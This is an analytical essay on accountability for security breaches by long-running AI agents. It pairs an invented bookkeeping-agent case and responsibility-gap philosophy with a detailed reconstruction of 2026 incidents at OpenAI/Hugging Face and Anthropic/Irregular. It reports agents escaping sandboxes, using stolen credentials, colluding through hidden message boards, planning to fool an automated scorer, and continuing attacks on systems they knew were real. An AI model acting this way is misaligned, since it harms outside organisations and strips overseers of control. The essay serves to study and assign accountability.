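# Accountability when long-running AI agents cause security breaches

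## What is an accountability gap, and why do long-running agents open one?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that takes a series of actions towards a goal. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes an agent as a system that takes in information from its surroundings, keeps track of its progress, makes and carries out plans, and changes things outside itself. A long-running agent does this for hours, days or weeks with little or no human review of its steps. Some of these agents have entered computer systems that nobody told them to enter. This is a security breach, which means access to a computer system, account or data without the permission of whoever controls it.

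Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain an action, be judged on it and bear consequences. After an agent causes a breach, it is often unclear who has that duty. An accountability gap exists when harm has occurred but no person or body can be found, or fairly required, to answer for it. This can happen because the records no longer show who should answer, or because the records are complete but everyone in them has a reasonable excuse. Philosophers, who usually speak of a "responsibility gap", have written mostly about the second case.

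### The parties, and an invented case

Suppose a bookkeeper at a furniture wholesaler asks an agent to match two years of freight invoices against delivery records. The job takes nine days. On the fourth day, the agent finds that the wholesaler has no records for about 300 deliveries, because the haulier keeps them on its own server. The agent finds a password to the haulier's system in an old message, signs in, and copies the records, along with those of forty other customers in the same folder. Then it finishes the matching and reports that every invoice has a delivery record. Nobody had told the agent whether it could enter the haulier's system.

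The developer is the company that trained the model. The operator is the party that configures the agent and runs it when it acts. In this example, the operator is an accounting-software firm that rents the model from the developer, connects it to its customers' mail and files, and runs it on its own servers. A developer that runs its own agent is also the operator. The user is the person who sets the task, here the bookkeeper. An evaluator is a person or body, inside or outside the developer, that tests a model's abilities or behaviour. Here, the evaluator is a testing company that tried the model before its release and reported that it occasionally used passwords it came across. The affected party is the person or organisation whose system, account or data the agent entered. Here that is the haulier, and arguably the forty customers too.

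In an ordinary case of agency, a landlord authorises an estate agent to let a flat, and the authority comes from one principal. But Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an AI agent works under instructions from its user and its developer at once. The software firm adds a third set of instructions.

### Cause, blame, accountability and liability

"Who is responsible?" combines several questions, one of which is causal. Under the standard test, a person is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without what they did or failed to do. The political theorist Thompson (2017) warns in *Designing Responsibility* that this test settles little, because it identifies one causal factor among many. Every party in the invented case meets this test, including whoever at the haulier once put the password in a message.

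Moral blame also requires that the person did not act in ignorance or under compulsion, though on Thompson's account ignorance is an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Accountability is a relationship between people. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of public accountability, in which an actor has to explain and justify conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Someone can owe an account without being to blame. The director of the software firm, for example, owes the haulier an account even if no employee did anything wrong. Legal liability is what a court can enforce, and it can fall on a company that is morally blameless.

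On the usual view, the agent is a cause of the breach but is not accountable for it. Its developer or operator can retrain it, restrict its tools or switch it off, but it has no career to lose. A human operator chooses an action knowing that they may have to answer for it later, whereas the consequences of an agent's action fall on the people and institutions around it. DeBardeleben (2026) calls this difference "accountability asymmetry" in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*.

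### Matthias's argument

The worry predates language models. Matthias raised it in *The responsibility gap* (2004) about "learning automata", machines that adjust their own behaviour while they work, with examples including lift controllers and Sony's robot dog.

The argument starts from the premise that we can justly hold people responsible only for what they control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, control passes from the maker to the operator. The maker describes in a manual what the machine will do, and an operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something the manual does not provide for, responsibility returns to the maker. For example, we blame the user if a candle burns down the house, but the manufacturer if the candle explodes.

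Learning machines weaken this arrangement to varying degrees. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect every line. A neural network contains no list of what it has learned, so its makers can only infer this from tests. A system that learns on the job by trial and error must make mistakes to improve, so its maker has to permit them. With an autonomous agent, the maker loses still more control, because the agent acts outside the maker's "observation horizon" and the maker may hear of a fault too late to step in. The operator does not gain the control that the maker loses, since the machine may have better information than the operator or work too fast to follow.

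Matthias imagines a lift that has adapted to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The executive misses a meeting and the company loses a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the building's staff could not have prevented it. Nobody had enough control over the lift to be fairly blamed. Matthias adds that society cannot do without such machines, so it faces a responsibility gap.

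Part of this argument does not fit the bookkeeper's agent. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so the agent already had its tendency to use stray passwords when the job began, and the evaluator had seen it. The material that the agent has collected and written down does change during a run. Matthias gives only a few lines to the point about the observation horizon, but it fits much better now than it did in 2004.

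The weakest joint in the argument, I would suggest to any reader weighing it, is the word "predict".

 

Matthias asks whether anyone could have foreseen the specific behaviour. He argues that statistics on how often lifts run well don't help to assign responsibility, because they don't rule out an error. Thompson, writing about oil companies and government agencies, requires only that an executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, even if the executive did not foresee a particular subordinate's act. Nobody could have met Matthias's standard by predicting that the agent would enter this haulier's server on the fourth day, but under Thompson's it matters that the developer already had a test report describing just such behaviour. Matthias does allow, in a footnote, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He sets this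 aside as a different point, but it is close to the main one when an agent causes a breach.

### Four gaps and many hands

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that Matthias treated four problems as one. He described a culpability gap, in which a harm occurs and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. A gap in moral accountability opens when people can no longer explain to one another why something happened, as when a doctor cannot give a patient the reasons behind a diagnosis made with an opaque system. The software firm would face this second gap if it could tell the haulier that its agent had signed in, but not why.

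Public accountability is the duty of public bodies to explain themselves to citizens. It suffers when the real decisions move to programmers, data analysts and private contractors whose work is hard for the public to scrutinise. This gap would also matter if a tax office had run the agent. Active responsibility is the duty to prevent future harm. A gap opens when those who design or use a system do not see prevention as their job, or lack the ability or motivation to do it. The engineer who connected the agent to the wholesaler's mail may have thought old passwords were the customer's responsibility, while the customer assumed the software firm had dealt with them.

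Large organisations produced gaps in culpability long before AI. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) analysed them as "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute in so many ways to a decision that it is difficult to ascribe moral responsibility to any one of them. Thompson later explained that punishing individuals means punishing some people who could not have prevented the outcome, while holding only the organisation responsible treats its members as all equally guilty or all excused, whatever each of them did.

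Thompson holds individuals more responsible than organisations like to, chiefly by rejecting bad excuses such as "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If that excuse clears one person, it also clears the next, and so on until nobody is responsible. Even so, the blame that individuals deserve can add up to much less than the harm. To cover the rest, Thompson proposes naming overseers in advance to monitor the organisation's structure and get its defects fixed, so that everyone knows whom to blame if the overseers fail to do so. They should be independent and well informed, which are hard to combine because the people who know most about an organisation tend to depend on it.

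An agent adds new kinds of influence on the outcome. Krook lists the standing instructions in the system prompt, the user's request, the text the model generates, and whatever tools, sensors and other agents return. In the hypothetical case, one of the decisive inputs was a message that someone at the haulage company had written years earlier.

### What duration adds

All of this could happen in a ten-minute run, but in a nine-day run each human decision has to cover far more actions. The bookkeeper made one request, and the agent may have taken 20,000 actions based on it. That proportion is realistic. In July 2026, an agent that OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. DeBardeleben reports that it took roughly 17,600 actions over several days with no human directing each step. Checking the steps one at a time might not have helped much, because, as Chu notes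 of attacks on agents, authorised actions can cause harm in combination even when no single action is harmful. The bookkeeper's agent had permission to read old messages and open web pages, and the harm came from using the two together.

The people overseeing the agent change as well. At a firm with three shifts a day, a nine-day run spans 27 shifts. The engineer on duty on the fourth night may have noticed a connection to an unfamiliar server and assumed the day shift had approved it. Two months later, the colleague who set the agent's permissions has taken another job. Thompson describes the same problem in organisations, where many people shape the structure over a long time, some of them have since left, and those who knew about a defect often had no power to fix it.

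In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme case, in which an agent earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner's death. If it then does harm, no responsible person can be found. Under maritime law, a court can arrest and sell a ship when its owner is out of reach, and they suggest that a court might likewise seize an agent's funds or software. The bookkeeper's agent doesn't require this approach, because the companies behind it can be found.

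Evidence can also be lost over time. The main record of what an agent did is the transcript, which stores its reasoning, messages and actions during one run. Suppose the software firm deletes transcripts 30 days after a run ends. After that, it may be impossible to establish who should answer for a breach, even if someone clearly should.

How much this matters depends on how long each of four stages takes after a breach. The first is detection, and the detection lag is the time until the operator or the affected party notices the breach. Attribution means establishing which agent acted, on whose task and under whose control. Notification means telling the affected party. The notification lag starts when the operator discovers the breach, so it includes any time the operator spends on attribution first. Public disclosure happens when people who were not involved can learn of the breach.

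| Part | What ends it in the invented case | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | An engineer at the software firm, going through old network records, sees traffic to the haulier's server | 77 |
| Attribution | The firm traces the traffic to the bookkeeper's task through its billing data | 91 |
| Notification | The firm's lawyers write to the haulier | 126 |
| Public disclosure | The haulier publishes a notice | 154 |

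The detection lag here is 77 days and the notification lag is 49. The firm deleted the transcript on day 35, six weeks before anyone knew that it mattered. Real cases may follow a different order. The affected party may notice first and have to do the attribution from outside, or a journalist may publish before the operator has told anyone. But the two lags need different explanations. An operator can argue that it was slow to detect a breach because the breach was hard to see. The opacity or unpredictability of machines doesn't explain the five weeks between day 91 and day 126, when the software firm already knew what had happened and who was affected.

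### Is there really a gap?

Some philosophers think the problem rests on a mistake. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that moral responsibility is a dynamic and flexible process that can accommodate new technology. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the case against gaps in two steps. If we can trace the harm to a person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fit subject for blame, then it was wrong to demand that someone be responsible, so there is still no gap.

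The second half of the fork would do little for the haulier, who has lost control of forty customers' records and wants an explanation. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, Tigard (2021) calls this demand for reasons answerability, and distinguishes it from both accountability in a narrow moral sense and judgements of character. Tigard grants that very often no one deserves punishment for a technological harm, but sees good reasons not to excuse humans from responsibility, and allows that someone may "take" responsibility without being to blame, as the director of the software firm could.

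*Find the Gap* disputes Matthias's premise about control. People often have incomplete knowledge and control, and if that were enough to remove responsibility, holding each other responsible would make no sense. On this view, the practice is justified partly because it makes people better at acting responsibly. That is a reason to hold the software firm to account even though its control was imperfect, since it will probably take more care over the next agent's permissions.

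Another way to play the problem down is to compare AI with bridges. Bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and we accept this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who attribute this argument to Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, reply that it comes close to assuming its conclusion, because what counts as reasonable care with AI is what's in dispute. Their reply seems right for long runs, because the software firm has no settled standards like those for bridges and would struggle to say how often a person should check a nine-day job.

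On these facts, the sceptics are more convincing about blame. No one foresaw the login, but the developer released the model when it already had the test report, and the software firm opened a mail archive to the agent and let it run for nine days without review. Identifiable people made those decisions with ordinary knowledge. If anything, too many people could be blamed. But if no evaluator had seen the tendency and the firm had taken every precaution then known, there would be less blame to assign, and Matthias's conclusion would look much stronger. The firm would still owe the haulier an explanation and a prompt letter. The sceptics also offer little help in finding the responsible person once the transcript is gone.

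Danaher accepts that gaps exist and argues that some of them are welcome. The argument covers only tragic choices, in which two obligations conflict, neither outweighs the other, and any decision leaves a moral stain. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it faces such a choice. People who must make such decisions carry guilt and blame that they may not deserve. A machine could decide without suffering for it, but this relieves people only if nobody later looks for a human to blame. Danaher also limits the argument to systems that people have reason to think reliable, and wants open deliberation before anyone hands a decision over.

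The obvious danger is "agency laundering", in which a company hides its part in a decision by passing it through a machine. Danaher concedes that this will tempt people but argues that it is not wrong when the choice is truly tragic. An agent's break-in will seldom involve such a choice. The bookkeeper's agent could have stopped and asked for the missing records without blame, and nobody had deliberated about giving it a dilemma. Danaher's suggestion of a social insurance fund still applies, because the fund could compensate the haulier whether or not anyone was at fault.

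### "The model went rogue"

How people describe a breach affects whom they hold accountable for it. DeBardeleben argues that saying a model "went rogue" misplaces accountability. On the available evidence, the agent that broke into Hugging Face was still pursuing its objective after the containment failed. People had set that objective, lowered the model's refusals and relied on the containment. Calling the model rogue suggests that the remedy is a better-behaved model, but DeBardeleben would rather ask how a test came to have real power over other people's systems. An article on AIhub similarly criticizes companies that cite a system's "autonomous nature", because this draws attention away from the human decisions about its training, permissions and deployment.

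People have long explained failures without blaming individuals. The commission that investigated the 11 September 2001 attacks declined to judge individuals, and Thompson quotes one of its co-chairs later admitting that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart".

The argument against calling agents "rogue" can go too far, because some do depart from what their developer or user intended and would have allowed. This is misalignment, and engineers need to know when it has happened. DeBardeleben does not deny this, but separates alignment, which concerns whether a model will behave well, from accountability, which concerns what happens when it does not. One objection is that nobody holds an autopilot to account either, and that making companies liable is enough. DeBardeleben calls this partly right, but liability has to take effect before the damage, as limits on what an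 agent may change and as records that someone can review. If the software firm had told the haulier that its agent had gone rogue, that might have been an acceptable description of the login, but it would have left out who gave the agent the mail archive and why no one looked at its work for nine days.

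## Who knew what, and when, in the Hugging Face breach?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. They first took data from Hugging Face's production servers on July 11, and Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. OpenAI did not learn that the agents were its own until July 20. By then its staff had seen signs of trouble at least three times, beginning in late May.

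Most of what outsiders know about those occasions comes from OpenAI. On August 26, the company published a 37-page technical report and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). As the newsletter Platformer points out, nothing obliged OpenAI to publish this much. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two people from METR, a research group that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They studied the agents' behaviour closely, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's handling of the incident. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word for what its staff did, and little explanation of why they did it.

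### What OpenAI was testing

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular known flaw and bring back a "flag", data that proves it got in. Outside researchers maintain ExploitGym, but OpenAI ran it on its own systems. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the maintainers had no part in running it.

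OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, because that determines which safeguards they need before release. A model that refuses to hack gets a low score however capable it is, so OpenAI reduced the models' refusals and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. It also left out the standing instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that it uses in its products. The need for an accurate measurement explains the missing classifiers well enough, but not why OpenAI ran no chain-of-thought monitoring on these tests, since automated review of a model's reasoning can be done without blocking anything or lowering a score.

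About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, without its usual safeguards.

With so much switched off, safety depended on the sandbox. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal package store. The store ran on Artifactory, a JFrog product, and could reach the internet. Many agents shared one login to the store.

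Many of the tasks also had no proper solution. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. OpenAI gave some agents enough computing budget to keep trying for days. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

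### How separate agents came to share messages

OpenAI meant these agents to work alone. On May 8, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task with links to files on Google Drive. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible, but the sandbox had no internet access, so the agent could not open the files. While looking for a workaround, the agent found that it could write a file into the package store.

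Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file it did not have. It left a note in the store that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became what OpenAI calls a message board. The agents did not have to break in, because OpenAI had given them the login. OpenAI believes the habit came partly from training. It teaches its models to divide up work through an official collaboration tool, and they seem to have kept doing so where they had no such tool.

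By May 26, agents had also used the store to reach the internet, helped by what they had read on the board. On the same day, other agents found six login keys that Hugging Face users had accidentally left exposed online, and used them to create a repository on the site. An agent had used another exposed key on May 13 to look for a missing file. Using someone else's key without permission is a security breach, though a much smaller one than July's. OpenAI has found no evidence that the May 26 activity was connected to the July intrusion, and does not say when it learned that agents had used the keys on May 13 and May 26.

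### Late May: an internal team sees the board

Around May 26, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission, so it knew that two of OpenAI's restrictions had failed. OpenAI has not disclosed which team it was, whether it told anyone who could halt training, or whether it could halt training itself. OpenAI's explanation is that people did not yet understand the broader implications.

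OpenAI kept training models. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) compiles a chronology from OpenAI's August talk at Black Hat, a security conference. According to the chronology, OpenAI began training a new "highly persistent" model on June 11, with access to the store and to the messages that earlier models had left there. OpenAI confirms that the model behind the July message board trained while the earlier board and the route to the internet were open.

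This makes the late-May sighting more important than it looks. The team saw the problem about two weeks before OpenAI began training the model that later drove the attack. Closing the store to notes then would have taken little effort. It might not have prevented the breach, since agents later found other places to leave messages. But OpenAI found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of this model's training runs, so the model probably learned some of the behaviour in those weeks.

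### June 27: the run continues

On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package store. The next day, a Saturday, a security tool alerted OpenAI to scanning activity inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the store as an improvised message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

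OpenAI has not published the responders' reasons. They may have taken the alarm as a sign that the test was working, since hacking is the task in ExploitGym. But the task did not include cooperating across sandboxes or moving through a service that OpenAI used for its own work, and the responders had seen agents do both. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the responders knew about the late-May sighting. If they had, they would have learned that the behaviour was at least a month old and had started with a spreadsheet and a protein file, neither related to hacking.

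It is also unclear who made the decision. The on-call staff "advised", which implies that someone else could have overruled them, but OpenAI does not say who that person was or whether the advice reached them. The agents kept their administrator access for another eight days. OpenAI describes the June 27 alert in the body of its technical report but omits it from the table of key events at the end and from the shorter summary.

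### July 5 to 7: a repair and a restart

Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use crashed the store. After an alert on July 5, OpenAI opened a security incident. This time the responders found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised, along with other evidence that the agents had taken control of the store. They took it offline, kept a copy of its contents, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. On July 6, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog. The rebuilt store started empty, so the message board disappeared as a side effect.

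Judged as a response to a software flaw, this was quick and competent. However, OpenAI writes that at the time, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. Responders had identified the board on June 27, so OpenAI as an organisation knew about it on July 5, eight days later. Both statements can be true if the finding never reached those leaders.

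The tests resumed on July 7. According to METR, OpenAI approved the restart, and its researchers launched experiments with tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days. Neither METR nor OpenAI identifies who approved it.

Whether the restart was reasonable depends on what that person knew. Someone who knew only about July 5 would have thought that agents had found a hole and OpenAI had closed it. Someone who also knew about late May and June 27 would have seen agents getting round their restrictions for six weeks, and would have expected them to look for another hole. The earliest runs that METR examined began at about 21:00 UTC on July 7, and a few minutes after midnight agents reached the public internet through a new hole. By the following afternoon they had set up a new message board in the rebuilt store.

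The restart is the hardest to defend of the decisions made before the breach. Acting on June 27 would have required the on-call staff to interrupt work in progress because of an ambiguous alert. By July 7, OpenAI had confirmed that agents had taken over one of its own systems, and it only had to delay the restart. In fairness to whoever approved it, no one had yet seen agents go from a test into another company's production systems.

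### July 8 to 13: the breach

METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between July 8 and July 13. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One agent did much of the early coordination, handing out hundreds of assignments.

Hugging Face at first concluded that the agents had wanted to steal the test's solutions. According to METR, they broke in mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer. They had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. They could already produce the answers; *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they had a universal cheat within four hours. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents gained nothing from the break-in.

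The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets at Hugging Face. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's databases, cloud accounts, internal messaging and private network. They also copied private test data, including one file of 731 megabytes. In the summary Schneier quotes, Hugging Face reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to ExploitGym or a similar test, CyberGym. The agents also read records of search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and software it offers to the public.

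The agents' written reasoning contained clear warnings. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized". Another stopped because its task did not cover Hugging Face, but continued after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated this message as authorisation, although the other agent had no more authority than it did. A few agents refused to take part. Nobody at OpenAI acted on any of this at the time. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that reading agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring".

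Even the end of the attack does not trace back to a clear decision. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators METR had identified, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks an outside process shut them down but doesn't know why. Activity had already dropped when Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on July 13.

Hugging Face had missed warnings too. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the IT company noze, summarises Hugging Face's own findings. Several security tools had picked up signs of the attack while it was happening, but the alerts did not get the priority they needed and nobody combined them in time. Most of the intrusion took place over a weekend. Even so, Hugging Face detected and ended it within about two and a half days, without knowing where it came from.

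### July 16 to 21: two companies investigate the same attack

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in to the public on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company knew that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model was behind it. It thought someone might have tricked a commercial model into misbehaving or used a freely downloadable one without restrictions. It had also reported the attack to the police and other law enforcement agencies. Public disclosure came before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, whereas in the invented case of the haulier it came last.

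On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, calls what followed "a stunning turn of events". The disclosure had mentioned that the attacker seemed to use a framework built for security research. Twelve days earlier, OpenAI had found that agents in a security test had taken over its package store. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI connected this with the disclosure. The tests were still running, and agents had meanwhile turned back to OpenAI's network.

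At 12:03 UTC on Sunday, July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials connected with the package store. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI's staff now knew they had a serious problem inside their own network, but they had no indication yet that it involved Hugging Face.

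Responders found the link to the Hugging Face breach on July 20, when they discovered Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They asked the company to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and that its own investigation had turned up the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's package store.

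Some press accounts say that Hugging Face informed OpenAI. Willison comes close to that version, writing that OpenAI realised what had happened when Hugging Face told it the credentials already no longer worked. But OpenAI writes in its technical report that it made the link through its own investigation and its contact with Hugging Face, and then informed Hugging Face. The two versions largely describe the same exchange, in which OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about credentials it had found and learned their significance from the answer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports Hugging Face's statement that it learned only that week that OpenAI was responsible. Each company had evidence that the other needed, and Hugging Face may have had OpenAI's network name in its records for some days without recognising it.

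OpenAI (2026) announced its role on July 21 and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the activity on OpenAI's network, but Hugging Face had discovered the breach of its own systems. The announcement did not mention late May, June 27 or July 5. At Black Hat on August 5, OpenAI described the early message board and the July 4 crash. It described the late-May sighting and the June 27 advice in its report three weeks later. On July 21, Delangue said that Hugging Face believed there was "no malicious intent". According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

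### The intervals

The date of the late-May sighting is approximate, so the table counts from May 26.

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| May 26: internal team sees the message board | July 19: alert that leads OpenAI to stop the tests | 54 |
| June 27: on-call staff advise against stopping | July 19: the same alert | 22 |
| June 27: on-call staff advise against stopping | July 11: agents get into Hugging Face's servers | 14 |
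| July 5: OpenAI opens a security incident | July 11: agents get into Hugging Face's servers | 6 |
| July 7: tests restart | July 11: agents get into Hugging Face's servers | 4 |
| July 11: agents get into Hugging Face's servers | July 13: Hugging Face shuts them out | 2 |
| July 11: agents get into Hugging Face's servers | July 20: OpenAI connects its agents to the breach | 9 |
| July 16: Hugging Face discloses the breach | July 20: OpenAI connects its agents to the breach | 4 |
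| July 20: OpenAI connects its agents to the breach | July 21: OpenAI discloses its role | 1 |

OpenAI told Hugging Face about the main breach on the day it found out, a notification lag of less than a day, and told the public a day later. The detection lag was also short, but only because Hugging Face had good defences. A smaller company might not have noticed the agents and would then have depended on OpenAI, which took nine days to notice them. The longest delays came before the breach, when OpenAI already had warnings.

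### Several teams, each with part of the picture

OpenAI is clearly the company that has to answer for the breach. It trained the models, ran the agents and carried out the test, and it accepted that its models were responsible. It is much harder to say who inside OpenAI should answer for letting the tests continue.

One team had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet. The on-call staff had seen the message board and agents moving through the network. The responders on July 5 had seen agents take over a server. Each observation had a fairly innocent explanation. Agents often cheat on tests, and OpenAI later had to search millions of runs to find out how often these models had cheated. Hacking tests set off security alarms, and software has flaws that engineers fix. Together the observations are alarming, but OpenAI has not shown that anyone knew all of them before July 20.

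The way OpenAI classified problems may have contributed. Different specialists handle model behaviour and security, and a note from one agent to another looks like a model behaviour issue, while a compromised server is a security issue. OpenAI acknowledges that agents' actions do not always fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. It has since promised clearer rules on who must be told about such behaviour and who can stop a run or approve a restart.

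This is Thompson's problem of many hands, but it doesn't excuse everyone. Nobody could have predicted on July 7 that agents would enter Hugging Face four days later. However, OpenAI's staff had already seen enough to make another attempt to leave the sandbox quite predictable. The leaders of the response can say they did not know about the message board, but a large part of their job was to make sure that such findings reached them.

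OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in the summary published the same day that they "should have". OpenAI admits a fault with the second wording but doesn't say whose. If the June 27 responders wrote down their findings and nobody read them before the restart, the fault lies mostly with those who approved the restart or led the response. If no rule required the responders to pass on their findings, the fault lies with whoever was responsible for the rules. OpenAI has published neither the June 27 record nor the role of the person who approved the restart.

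## Who is the operator when several parties run an agent?

In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI was the developer, operator and evaluator, so the only difficulty was finding the responsible people inside the company. In the first seven months of 2026, agents also entered other organisations' systems during tests in which these roles were split between different bodies. In some of those cases, it is also debatable which company was responsible.

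The term "operator" implies that one party both configures and runs the agent. In a commissioned safety test, one company may write the prompt and store the transcripts while another builds the simulated network and picks the target. Each company then depends on settings that only the other can see.

### Claude in Irregular's tests

Irregular is an Israeli firm that AI developers hire to test how well a model can hack before they release it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is one of its customers. After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach on July 21, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on Thursday, July 23. That day, Anthropic found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its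 hacking tests. By Friday it had identified three breaches. On Monday, July 27, it notified Irregular and wrote to the three organisations. When it published its report on July 30, it had still not managed to reach one of them.

All three breaches began in capture-the-flag exercises. As in ExploitGym, the model had to fetch a "flag", here from a simulated machine. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. As in OpenAI's tests, the models ran without their usual filters on dangerous requests.

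In the breach with the worst impact, a real company had a web address under the name Irregular had invented for the target company. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one and broke in. It took credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic added that the model had deleted records. In every run, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, and carried on.

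In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry for Python packages. Fifteen real systems installed it during the roughly one hour it was up. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third breach, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

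Neither of the organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed a breach. The earliest of these breaches dates from April, so detection took up to about three months. A fourth breach, from January, went undetected for about seven months. Anthropic's first search had missed a batch of transcripts, and staff found them in August while gathering material for METR. From these they learned that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside system. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the model disabled its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It then tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test setup prevented it from quitting. It kept going, found a connection to the internet, gained administrator access to a third party's system and read one person's private information.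 The run ended only when the computing budget ran out.

### Two accounts of a misunderstanding

Anthropic attributes the open connection to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", but does not say what either company had understood. It also calls the problem a misconfiguration, which means that somebody chose a wrong setting, whereas a misunderstanding can occur even when every setting is what the person who chose it intended.

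Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the internet access as unintentional, which suggests a misconfiguration. But Irregular also writes that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. It plans a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup and assumptions with its customers. Perhaps some of Irregular's tests had internet access and others did not, and neither company checked which kind this one was. That would fit Irregular's account, but neither company has confirmed it.

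The companies also describe the agents' instructions differently. Anthropic says the prompt set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Irregular says the instructions included the target's name and the internal addresses where the model should find it, and did not tell the model to go after the real domain. Both descriptions can be true, because giving an agent the target's address doesn't put anything else off limits. But Anthropic's description suggests a fault in the prompt, while Irregular's suggests a fault in the model.

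Irregular traces the issue to a single scenario, but Anthropic reports that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Irregular's post deals mainly with the name clash and does not describe the software package or the 9,000 scanned targets.

Both companies have discussed the name clash more fully than any other case. In the table, "not public" means that neither has disclosed the answer.

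| Opus 4.7 and the real company | Anthropic | Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the prompt | Yes, including the statement about internet access | Chose the target's name; whether it wrote anything else is not public |
| Configured the network | Not public | Supplied the environment; who left the connection open is not public |
| Held the transcripts | Yes | Had logs; whether it had full transcripts is not public |
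| Could stop the run | Yes; it stopped all its hacking tests on July 23 | Disabled the test afterwards; whether it could end a run in progress is not public |
| Noticed the breach | July 24 | Not before Anthropic told it on July 27 |
| Notified the company | July 27, or later if this was the company it could not reach | Writes that it made sure affected parties knew; the date is not public |

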